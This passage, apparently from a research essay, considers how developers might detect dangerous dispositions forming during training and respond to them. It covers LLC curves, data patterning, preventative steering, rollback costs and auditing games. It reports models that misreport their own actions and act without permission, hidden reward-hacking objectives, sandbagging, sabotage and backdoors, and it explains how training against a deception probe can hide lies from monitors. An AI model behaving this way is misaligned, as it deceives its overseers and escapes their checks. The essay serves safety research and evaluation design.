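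OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which wasn't one of the models in the September pause. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). It wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken, and it would continue tasks without asking permission. This is the one case in which OpenAI held back a release because of a model's disposition, and behavioural tests found that disposition.

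Anthropic delayed pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks, but InfoCom reports that the company said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. The delay is therefore weak evidence of how Anthropic would respond to a warning.

These cases support part of the 2023 proposal's fourth premise, because they show that a developer will stop an expensive run when the evidence is concrete enough. They don't show that a developer would also stop one over an ambiguous internal signal.

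OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds that block training. Under the same guidelines, several senior managers review the safety case and each can veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. A developer could use an internal measurement as an early warning by setting a blocking threshold for it, once someone had shown that crossing the threshold meant danger.

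### Possible responses, from cheap to costly

A developer who gets a warning has options short of a pause. Each requires different information.

| Response | What the developer needs to know | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Test the checkpoint more closely | Roughly which ability or disposition to test | Staff time and some compute |
| Save checkpoints more often | That something is changing | Storage |
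| Change the data | Which examples encourage the structure | Side effects on other abilities |
| Steer the activations during training | A direction that represents the trait | Side effects, and a less trustworthy monitor |
| Roll back and retrain | When the structure began to form, and what to change | Repeated training |
| Halt the run | That continuing is too dangerous | Delay, and possibly the whole run |

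A bend in the LLC curve is enough to justify saving more checkpoints, and perhaps running a broad set of extra tests. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 2 terabytes. A checkpoint that can be used to resume training takes up several times that, but storing it is still a small expense for a frontier developer. Susceptibilities indicate which attention heads and which text are involved, so they could help researchers choose the tests. None of these measurements alone would justify halting the run.

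### Changing the data

The best evidence that filtering training data can prevent a dangerous capability comes from *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues. They trained three models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, filtering the data in different ways. As Barez and colleagues explain, the filters removed text related to biological weapons, using proxies for the most hazardous knowledge. The filtered models didn't acquire that knowledge, and adversarial fine-tuning did not easily restore it. Removing knowledge after training is less reliable because the model may still have the knowledge and only stop showing it. A later study filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents and did less damage to other abilities.

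But these researchers filtered the data before training began. If a warning came mid-run, the model would already have trained on some of the dangerous text, so the developer might have to roll back as well as filter. Filtering also requires knowing which text to remove, which is easier for virology than for deception. It can have side effects too. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues cite, deleting some people's personal information made a model more likely to memorise other people's.

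Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, use susceptibilities to choose the data. The matrix χ records how each measurement of the model's structure responds to each kind of data. For a small change h in the data weights, the measurements change by approximately χh. To produce a desired change m, they use

h = χ⁺m,

where χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of χ. When an exact solution exists, this gives the one with the smallest total squared change in the weights.

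For example, suppose a measurement rises by 2 for each unit of weight added to data A and falls by 1 for each unit added to data B. To lower the measurement by 1, the formula reduces the weight on A by 0.4 and increases the weight on B by 0.2, for a total effect of −0.8 − 0.2 = −1. Reducing A alone would require a change of 0.5, whose square is 0.25. The squares of the two smaller changes add up to 0.20.

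They tested this on the induction circuit, using the small two-layer language model from earlier studies. They had already used susceptibility analysis to identify the tokens most associated with the circuit. They retrained the model with the loss on those tokens multiplied by 0, 1, 2 or 4, using four seeds for each weight. A weight of 0 almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming, while weights of 2 and 4 made them form sooner. Models trained with a weight of 4 often had three induction heads, compared with one or sometimes two in ordinary training.

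This is good evidence that researchers can use an internal measurement to control whether a structure forms. It's less clear that they need one for this circuit, which anyone who understands induction could probably suppress by giving less weight to repeated sequences.

Another of Wang and Murfet's experiments is more relevant to dispositions. Small transformers had to judge whether strings of brackets were correctly nested. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. A model could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by counting the brackets. They used the omitted strings to tell which rule a model had learned, since a model that only counts gets them wrong.

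They trained 100 models on each of three datasets. With the original data, average accuracy on the omitted strings was 31 per cent. They then added strings that were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, which they had used susceptibilities to identify as hard for the nesting rule. Average accuracy fell to 0.4 per cent, and all 100 models learned to count. Adding strings that had nearly equal numbers of opening and closing brackets raised the average to about 50 per cent.

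The last result went in the intended direction for an unexpected reason. Wang and Murfet had meant to raise the LLC of the counting solution so that training would favour it less. Instead, the LLC fell for both solutions, but much further for the nesting solution. They suggest the change in the data may have been too large for an approximation that assumes small changes.

The experiment resembles the problem of deception because the two solutions behave identically on the training data. However, Wang and Murfet had fully trained models of both kinds and a test that could tell them apart. They also chose each change to the data before training started and left adjusting the data during a run to future work. A developer responding to an alarm would have to make such adjustments during a run, when the model was already partly trained.

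### Steering during fine-tuning

Developers could use persona vectors to respond to a warning during fine-tuning. Runjin Chen and colleagues found that adding an unwanted trait's vector to a model's activations during training, which they call "preventative steering", could limit how much of the trait the model acquired. Suppose a model would give answers like those in the fine-tuning data if its activations moved 3 units towards "evil". Training would normally change the weights to produce that shift. If the developer adds the 3 units, the shift is already present, so training changes the weights less. When the developer stops adding the vector after training, the activations return to roughly where they were before fine-tuning.

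The developer has to know which trait to prevent and be able to find its vector. The evidence comes from fine-tuning, and nobody seems to have shown that the method would prevent a trait from forming over months of pretraining or RL.

### The monitor-and-intervene loop

Barez and colleagues consider the work on persona vectors an example of their whole loop (monitoring, setting limits, intervening and re-evaluating), though only in fine-tuning. A developer measures movement along a trait's vector, flags data likely to produce that trait, steers during training, and checks the result. No published system does all of this at scale.

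Under its 2026 procedures, OpenAI monitors activations, has rules for when to pause, and tests safeguards before resuming. These cover parts of the loop, but they mainly concern whether a model has escaped its environment or exceeded its permissions. To complete the loop for a disposition, OpenAI would have to detect the disposition forming, change the training to prevent it, and show that it hadn't come back in later checkpoints. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it said it hoped to use the same base model for further RL runs. That would be a kind of rollback, but one that followed a test on a trained model rather than an alarm during training.

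### Training against the warning signal

A developer might make the warning signal part of the training objective, for example by reducing the reward whenever a deception probe goes off. Training would then favour any change that lowered the probe's score, whether or not it made the model honest.

Suppose a probe's score is the first coordinate of an activation. When the model lies, that coordinate is 2, and later layers use it to keep the lie consistent. If the developer penalises the score, training can move the 2 to the second coordinate and adjust the later layers to read it there. The probe then gives the same lie a score of zero. In a large model, training could move the 2 to any of thousands of other coordinates.

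The earlier cases suggest this risk is real. BERT learned another strategy when researchers penalised syntactic attention, and in BLOCK-EM misalignment returned after researchers constrained the features known to drive it. The same hazard affects written reasoning. Charnock and colleagues report that a technical error at Anthropic made rewards depend partly on the model's private reasoning in 8 per cent of training episodes. This could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to the grader, even if it doesn't reflect what the model is doing. OpenAI's guidelines recommend hiding a model's reasoning from automated graders but still penalising the misbehaviour itself.

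Training against a warning signal can weaken it. Suppose that of 100 possible runs, 50 are safe, 40 are dangerous and set off the alarm, and 10 are dangerous but don't. If the developer rejects every run that sets off the alarm, 10 of the remaining 60 are dangerous, or 17 per cent. Suppose the developer instead trains against the signal, which fixes half of the 40 detected runs and hides the problem in the other half. None of the 100 runs now sets off the alarm, and 30 are dangerous. That's better than the original 50, but the lack of an alarm is now much weaker evidence of safety, because 30 per cent of the runs without one are dangerous rather than 17 per cent.

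A developer can limit this problem by keeping at least one measurement out of training and using it only to check the result. Wang and Murfet did something similar when they used susceptibilities to choose data, then used attention patterns to measure the induction heads. For the same reason, a developer who has steered along a persona vector shouldn't rely on that vector alone to show that the trait is absent.

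The precaution also has to cover indirect training against an alarm. A developer who keeps changing the data and rolling back until the alarm stops is selecting models that don't set it off.

### When is an uncertain alarm worth a rollback?

Rolling back works only if the developer returns to a point before the structure formed and then changes something. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers restarted training from different checkpoints with new random noise. Models restarted from early checkpoints could reach quite different solutions, but those restarted from later ones reached closely related solutions. So a new random seed may be enough to change the outcome after a rollback to an early checkpoint, while a rollback to a later one probably needs different data or rewards.

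The damage may also have spread beyond the model, because developers use models to generate training data and grade other models. IT之家 reports that OpenAI therefore wants to be able to trace every downstream use of a misaligned model.

Suppose a training run lasts 100 days and costs $1 million a day. An alarm goes off on day 60, and saved checkpoints show that the structure began to form just after day 50. Rolling back to day 50 would mean repeating $10 million of training. If the developer knew only that the structure began to form sometime after day 20, they would have to roll back to day 20 and repeat $40 million of training.

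The developer could instead finish the run, test the model on day 100, and return to day 50 only if the tests confirmed the danger. Returning then would cost $50 million, so if the alarm has a probability p of being real, waiting costs an average of 50p million dollars. Rolling back immediately is cheaper when p is above 20 per cent.

In the earlier example of a monitor with many false alarms, p was about 8 per cent. At that level, waiting costs $4 million on average, so the developer shouldn't roll back yet. If the independent follow-up test in that example also finds a problem, p rises to about 45 per cent and the average cost of waiting rises to about $22 million, which makes rolling back the better choice.

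Detecting a real problem earlier would also save money. If the best behavioural test had detected it on day 70, rolling back then would have cost $20 million. Rolling back ten days earlier, when the internal signal appeared, would have cost $10 million less.

These sums assume that the tests on day 100 work. Suppose they miss half of the real cases, and releasing a dangerous model causes $1 billion of harm. With p at 8 per cent, the average cost of waiting becomes

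0.08 × (0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 1,000) = 42,

or $42 million. Even if a rollback succeeds only half the time, it would save $21 million on average for a cost of $10 million, although more than nine in ten alarms are false. A weak alarm is therefore most valuable for a danger that later tests are likely to miss, such as deception. But a developer can't do this calculation without an estimate of p, and for deception no one has measured how often an internal alarm during training is right.

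## Auditing games with planted objectives, and a test that would settle the question

To measure how often an alarm is right, researchers need models whose dispositions someone knows, and investigators who don't know them. Auditing games provide both. One team trains a model to have a hidden objective, and other teams try to identify the objective by investigating the model.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a game like this in 2025. They gave a language model a hidden reward-hacking objective, then trained it further to conceal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four auditing teams found the objective. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that Marks and colleagues also analysed eight auditing techniques.

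This is encouraging, since the model had learned to hide its objective. But the teams weren't also given harmless models to audit, so we can't tell from this game how often auditors would report an objective that wasn't there.

### Automated investigators and harmless decoys

Human teams can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic therefore gave the same challenge to an agent, a language model that uses tools over many steps. It won 13 per cent of the time. Single agents tended to fixate on their early guesses, but running many in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42 per cent. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to winning. The researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so its success rate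 may be unrepresentative.

*AuditBench* reports a different result about which tools help most. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, in 56 models. An agent investigated each model and then made ten guesses at the planted behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The best tool, which has a second language model write varied openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58 per cent, higher than any tool that reads or alters activations.

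The way the researchers planted the behaviours may explain part of the disagreement. They trained some models on documents describing the behaviour and others on examples of it. Among models given the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing, tools that use activations raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent for those trained on documents, but only from 33.5 to 34.4 per cent for those trained on examples. Sheshadri and colleagues based the document method on the work of Marks and colleagues, so the original game may have favoured interpretability tools.

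Some attempts failed even though the tool had found something useful. One model had learned to present hard-coded answers to test cases as complete solutions. A sparse autoencoder picked out features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. An early-warning signal could also turn up a useful clue that investigators fail to follow up.

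*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added harmless models to the auditing game. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. In the final game, investigators received two sandbagging models and three harmless ones, and any of the five could have distracting habits such as overusing double negatives. After 160 person-hours, the investigators had classified only one model correctly, having missed one sandbagger and labelled all three harmless models as sandbaggers. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly. Deception probes correctly indicated one of the sandbaggers, but the distracting habits also triggered the probes.

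Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, got a better result with easier targets. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work without trying to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless models. A researcher working with an automated agent correctly identified all five within two hours. Working alone, the agent found only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged incriminating transcripts from the other two, but this evidence was lost when it summarized and averaged scores over about 2,100 transcripts. An LLC estimate could lose rare evidence in the same way.

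None of these games is large enough to measure a false-alarm rate. Taylor and colleagues used six harmless models across their trial and final games. Even if the investigators had cleared all six, the true false-alarm rate could still have been as high as 39 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

### Are planted objectives easier to find?

Researchers often worry that a planted objective is easier to find than one that arises naturally. The best evidence for this comes from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), by Minder, Dumas and colleagues. They compared the activations of 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with those of the originals, and could tell from the differences what the fine-tuning had been about, even on seemingly unrelated text. They conclude that these traces are artificially strong, because realistic training uses varied data with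 many aims and would leave weaker, more scattered traces. They recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible when planting a behaviour.

Sheshadri and colleagues accept that this may apply to their own models. *AI Deception* (2025) similarly describes deception that emerges by itself as far harder to detect than deception deliberately trained into a model.

The bias could also go the other way. Taylor and colleagues let one team train models specifically to fool the investigators, which may have made those models harder to catch than models that learn to sandbag by accident. A model that learned to sandbag by accident might, for example, reveal its strategy by reasoning about it in writing.

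Nobody knows which effect is larger, but in *AuditBench* the training method affected the agent's success more than the tools did. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, a wider gap than the one between the best tool and ordinary conversation. A good result on one kind of planted objective is therefore weak evidence about another kind, and even weaker evidence about natural objectives.

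A test of early warning can plant a disposition partway through a run, but only by changing the training data or rewards at that point. A monitor could respond to this change whether or not a disposition forms.

### What no one has tested

All these games use finished models. No published auditing game appears to give investigators the checkpoints in order. There also seems to be no published study that follows the LLC or susceptibilities while a planted objective or backdoor forms. (A backdoor is a behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a certain trigger.)

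Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, come closest. They sample weights near those of a finished model, much as researchers do to estimate the LLC, and record how the loss on each input varies across the samples. The loss on an ordinary picture of an aeroplane rises and falls with the losses on trusted pictures of aeroplanes. If the model labels a picture "aeroplane" only because of a planted checkerboard pattern, the correlation is weaker. On language models, the method reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 across several kinds of backdoor, including in models with deliberately disguised activations.

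Their explanation suggests that the LLC might miss a backdoor. A backdoor has to leave ordinary behaviour intact, so they argue that it must lie mainly in directions where the loss on ordinary data is nearly flat. In a direction with curvature μ, the variance of the samples is approximately

1 / (βμ + γ),

where β is the weight given to the data and γ is the strength of the pull towards the checkpoint. If β is 100 and γ is 1, the variance is about 0.01 when μ is 1, and 1 when μ is 0. The sampler therefore moves most in the flat directions, which helps to expose the backdoor on an input that triggers it. But flat directions add little to an LLC measured on ordinary data, so the LLC curve might barely move while the backdoor forms.

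### A test with matched runs

Earlier work has proposed or used several parts of a decisive test. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends that developers automatically test both behaviour and internals at every checkpoint. *AI Deception* calls for assessments that follow deceptive behaviour through training, and Barez and colleagues call for prospective validation of warning signals. Taylor and colleagues used harmless decoys, and Howe registered forecasts and blocked the predicted event in some runs. The combination below, including its sample sizes and pass marks, is new.

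The organisers train 60 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair start from the same checkpoint with the same seed. At a secret, randomly chosen step, both switch to new training material. In one run, the new material produces a dangerous disposition. In the other, it produces a harmless change, such as a new skill or writing style. Because both runs switch at the same step, a monitor that merely detects new data will raise false alarms.

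Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, show that matched pairs are feasible. They fine-tuned models on harmful requests, with answers that complied in one run and refused in the other, and kept everything else the same, including the order of the examples. They described each model's change in weights as a mixture of two reference changes, one from harmful training and one from harmless training. Their score is the harmful share of this mixture. For example, if the best fit uses 0.3 of the harmful reference and 0.9 of the harmless one, the score is 0.3 / 1.2 = 0.25. On the matched pairs, this score had an AUROC of 0.988. But the size of the change in weights alone had an AUROC of 0.74, so the organisers of a decisive test would have to match size as well. They could discard any pair in which the weights, or the predictions on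 ordinary text, changed by very different amounts in the two runs.

The organisers plant the disposition in 30 of the pairs. In the other 30, they create conditions in which it can arise without training on examples of it. They could train one run on bad advice, which can cause emergent misalignment, and the harmless run on sound advice. They could also use reinforcement learning with a loophole in the grader, and close the loophole for the harmless run. Some of the runs meant to develop the disposition never will, so the organisers will need spares.

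A referee who knows each disposition then decides when it appeared, using a test that neither team sees. The referee can write questions that target the disposition directly and collect thousands of responses per checkpoint. The disposition counts as present once misbehaviour exceeds a fixed rate, such as 1 per cent, at two checkpoints in a row.

### The two teams

One team uses the loss curve and developmental measurements, such as the LLC and susceptibilities. The comparison team uses the loss curve, behavioural evaluations and probes. It should have the best versions available, including the score that Bao and colleagues calculate from weights. Barez and colleagues also describe a way to estimate how often a model will show rare harmful behaviour, by extrapolating from a small sample of queries to up to 1,000 times as many.

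Both teams practise on runs with known outcomes. The test then uses families of dispositions that weren't in the practice runs, because the trait monitor for emergent misalignment did badly when it was calibrated without the relevant kind of data. Neither team sees the training data, since they would find the planted examples by searching it.

Each team registers its alarm rule with an outside body before receiving the first test checkpoint. It then receives the checkpoints one at a time, and after each one it must decide whether to raise the alarm before it gets the next. After an alarm, the team has two hours to write one guess about what has formed. Judges who don't know which team wrote the guess decide whether it is correct.

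Both teams get the same staff time and compute. Taylor and colleagues allowed 32 person-hours per model in their first phase. At that rate, 120 runs would take each team 3,840 person-hours, so the alarms have to be automatic. A reasonable limit for each team's compute is 20 per cent of the amount used for training, similar to what OpenAI uses for monitoring. The first LLC estimates for Pythia-1B used about 430,000 tokens per checkpoint, or 21.5 million tokens for 50 checkpoints. To stay within the limit, each run would have to train on at least 108 million tokens. All 120 runs would then take about 13 billion tokens, or roughly 4 per cent of the 300 billion assumed earlier for training Pythia-1B once. A sampler that stays closer to the checkpoint may need more tokens.

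Susceptibilities are far more expensive. Baker and colleagues report a cost of $5,000 per checkpoint for Pythia-1.4B, and at that rate mapping every checkpoint of every run would cost $30 million. The developmental team would probably have to use another signal as the alarm and save susceptibilities for working out what had formed.

### How many runs, and what would count

A rule with a true false-alarm rate of 5 per cent has a 4.85 per cent chance of raising no false alarms in 59 harmless runs, and a 5.1 per cent chance in 58, by the same calculation as for Howe's 33 clean runs. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 5 per cent therefore takes at least 59 clean runs, and 60 pairs provide one more than that. The harmless runs must include many kinds of change, or they could miss a problem like the one that Howe's trap language exposed.

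This standard is strict enough that a good monitor, with a true false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, would fail about 45 per cent of the time. The organisers could instead plan for 93 harmless runs and allow one false alarm, which gives the same guarantee but would fail the good monitor only about 24 per cent of the time. They have to choose between these plans in advance, because adding runs after a false alarm would give a bad monitor a second chance to pass.

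The developmental team wins a run on lead time if its alarm comes before the referee's onset and beats the comparison team's alarm by a registered margin, such as 5 per cent of the run. A team with an even chance of winning each run would win 20 or more out of 30 about 5 per cent of the time, so the pass mark is 20 wins, applied separately to the planted and natural dispositions. Both teams must meet the same limit on false alarms, since a team could otherwise win by raising the alarm at every change. If the comparison team exceeds the limit, the organisers use the referee's onset in place of its alarms.

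| Developmental team's result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| No false alarms, at least 20 wins of each kind, and at least 20 correct names of each kind | Supports early warning of dangerous structure |
| No false alarms and at least 20 wins of each kind, but too few correct names | Supports early warning that something needs testing |
| Seven or more false alarms | Counts against the claim, because the false-alarm rate is probably above 5 per cent |
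| Ten or fewer wins of each kind | Counts against the claim, because simpler measurements usually do as well |
| One to six false alarms, or 11 to 19 wins of either kind | Leaves the question open |
| Passes on planted dispositions only | Leaves the question open for natural ones |

The second row corresponds to the modest aim of the 2023 proposal, which was to tell evaluators when and where to look.

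These conclusions would apply only to models and dispositions like those in the test. A pass at one billion parameters would justify repeating the test on a larger model, but not relying on the alarm in a frontier run. A failure would be more informative about planted backdoors, which probably form in much the same way in models of any size, than about dispositions that only larger models can acquire.

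*Timaeus in 2024*, a review of the organisation's work, claims that the LLC can reveal stage boundaries that don't show in the loss. The proposed test is harder for the LLC to pass, because the comparison team also has probes and behavioural evaluations. If the developmental team won, the organisers should run its alarm rule again on the same checkpoints with Fisher information in place of the LLC, using the practice runs to set the new threshold. If the rule worked equally well, developers could get the warning without estimating the LLC.
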